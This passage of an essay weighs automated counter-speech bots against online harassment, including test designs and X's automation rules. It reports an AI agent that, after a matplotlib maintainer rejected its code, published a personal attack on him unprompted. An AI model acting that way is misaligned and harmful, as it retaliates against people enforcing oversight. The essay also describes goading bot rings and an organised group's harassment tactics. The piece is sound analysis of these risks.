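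Hutchins ran the bot for three days. One user reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it, and the account went private after Hutchins revealed the trick. Another argued with the bot under the post where he was explaining the trick, and continued after he told them it was a bot. So the bot can hold some people's attention, and some don't notice that it's a machine. But the test had no comparison group, and the striking examples come from the bot's builder. It also measured how long people spent with the bot, while the case for the bot depends on whether they sent less abuse to others.

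Hutchins, or anyone else harassed by enough accounts, could run a better test by randomly blocking half the accounts on the watchlist, giving the other half the bot, and counting how many in each group attack somebody else over the next week. If half of the blocked accounts did so and only 40 percent of those given the bot did, about 390 accounts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The count would have to cover public posts only, and going private would have to be recorded as a separate outcome.

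If many people ran such bots, harassers would start to suspect that any calm reply came from one. That might spoil the fun of trolling, but it would also give Colin an easy way to dismiss Ruth. Other people already use similar bots on users who have done nothing wrong. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* describes bots in December 2024 that "respectfully" disagreed with ordinary posts to goad the posters into arguing. The motive was unclear, though one theory was that somebody was refining a tool to rent out. Willison (2026) found that such software was called "reply guy tools" and that its replies on X often ended in a question to waste more of the reader's time.

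### When the harasser is software

Harassers have also been able to automate their posts for years. In 2022 the machine-learning specialist Yannic Kilcher trained a model on 134.5 million posts from a notoriously racist and sexist board on the forum 4chan, then let it post there. Ten bots wrote 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of the board's traffic, according to Mellor (2022). Each bot averaged about one post per minute, using a model that is primitive by today's standards.

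The organised abuse that Garland and colleagues describe took a lot of work. Reconquista Germanica interviewed recruits and issued daily orders. Its instructions recommended targeting young women straight out of university, looking for a weak point in the family, and keeping a stock of insults to adapt to each person. This is much closer to harassment of a particular person than anything in the bot experiments, and a language model makes it easy to adapt the insults.

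An agent may also attack someone without orders. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, rejected a code change from an AI agent because the project requires a human to take part and understand the code. The agent then published a personal attack on him of about 1,100 words, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication. The file that set the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and call things out, but showed no sign of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety limits, according to a follow-up on The Shamblog.

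The maintainer, like Ruth, was enforcing his community's rules. If agents like this become common, objecting to software may carry some of the risk of objecting to people. Nobody seems to know how common they are now. Matias (2026), who asked on Mastodon in November whether anyone was collecting examples, expects both deliberate and accidental harassment by agents to increase.

Counter-speech does little against a harasser that is an AI agent. An agent has no employer or family to be embarrassed in front of, and it can answer an appeal to empathy like any other text. The reply can still help the target and other readers, but a volunteer who tries to win the argument may be debating an agent that can keep replying indefinitely. If the counter-speech is automated too, two bots could fill a thread without any human involvement. Reporting the account is a better use of a volunteer's time, provided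 the volunteer can tell that it is run by an agent.

### What X allows

X restricts automated replies more than replies written by volunteers. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, ban automated replies to people who haven't asked for them, including replies to posts found by keyword search alone. The recipient must have opted in, must be able to opt out easily, and may get only one automated reply per interaction. Anyone running an AI reply bot also needs written approval from X in advance and must still meet the other conditions.

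These rules exclude the usual design for a counter-speech bot, because harassers rarely agree to receive corrections. The system in the Polish test, which searched for hateful posts and answered them uninvited, would break the rules today. X has also blocked such replies technically. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that since 23 February 2026, programs using X's official software interface have been able to reply to a post only if its author has mentioned or quoted the account. Large enterprise customers appear to be exempt.

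A bot like Hutchins's is harder to judge, because X treats a reply to your post as a sign that the person is willing to hear from you. But X's *Developer Guidelines* require an "Automated" label and the operator's name on the profile, and forbid bots from impersonating humans, so a decoy that followed the rules would fool few people. Trying to annoy somebody into posting more abuse may also violate the ban on automated activity that incites harassment.

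One design does seem to fit. Users already call on Grok by tagging it, and a counter-speech bot could work the same way. Ruth would tag the bot in her reply to Colin, and it would answer her, at her request, in the thread where his insult appears. X would still have to approve the bot. Ruth's tag would also show readers that a person had objected, which an unattended bot can't do. Writing aids are simpler still, because if Ruth pastes in a draft and posts it herself, she isn't automating anything.

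X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026). *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that some of the spammers had been using X's own Grok to post replies. In August, X gave businesses a way to build their own automated response agents (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). In October, it began requiring suspected bot accounts to prove that a human runs them, with a selfie video or a fingerprint or face scan (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*).

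The October check confirms that a person is holding the phone but not who writes the posts, so a harasser who posts text from a language model can still pass it. A volunteer who pastes in replies quickly might trigger the check by accident, and if she already worries about harassers finding her, she may be reluctant to send anyone a selfie video.

Under these rules, X and forums that set their own rules are best placed to test replies at volume. Dana's forum could announce that a bot will sometimes answer abusive posts, then randomly choose each week whether the bot answers all of them, one in five, or none. Comparing weeks would reveal effects that an experiment on individuals misses, such as regulars learning to ignore the bot. One forum would give too little data, and habits would carry over from week to week, so a better version would use a few dozen forums and keep each at one reply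 rate for months.
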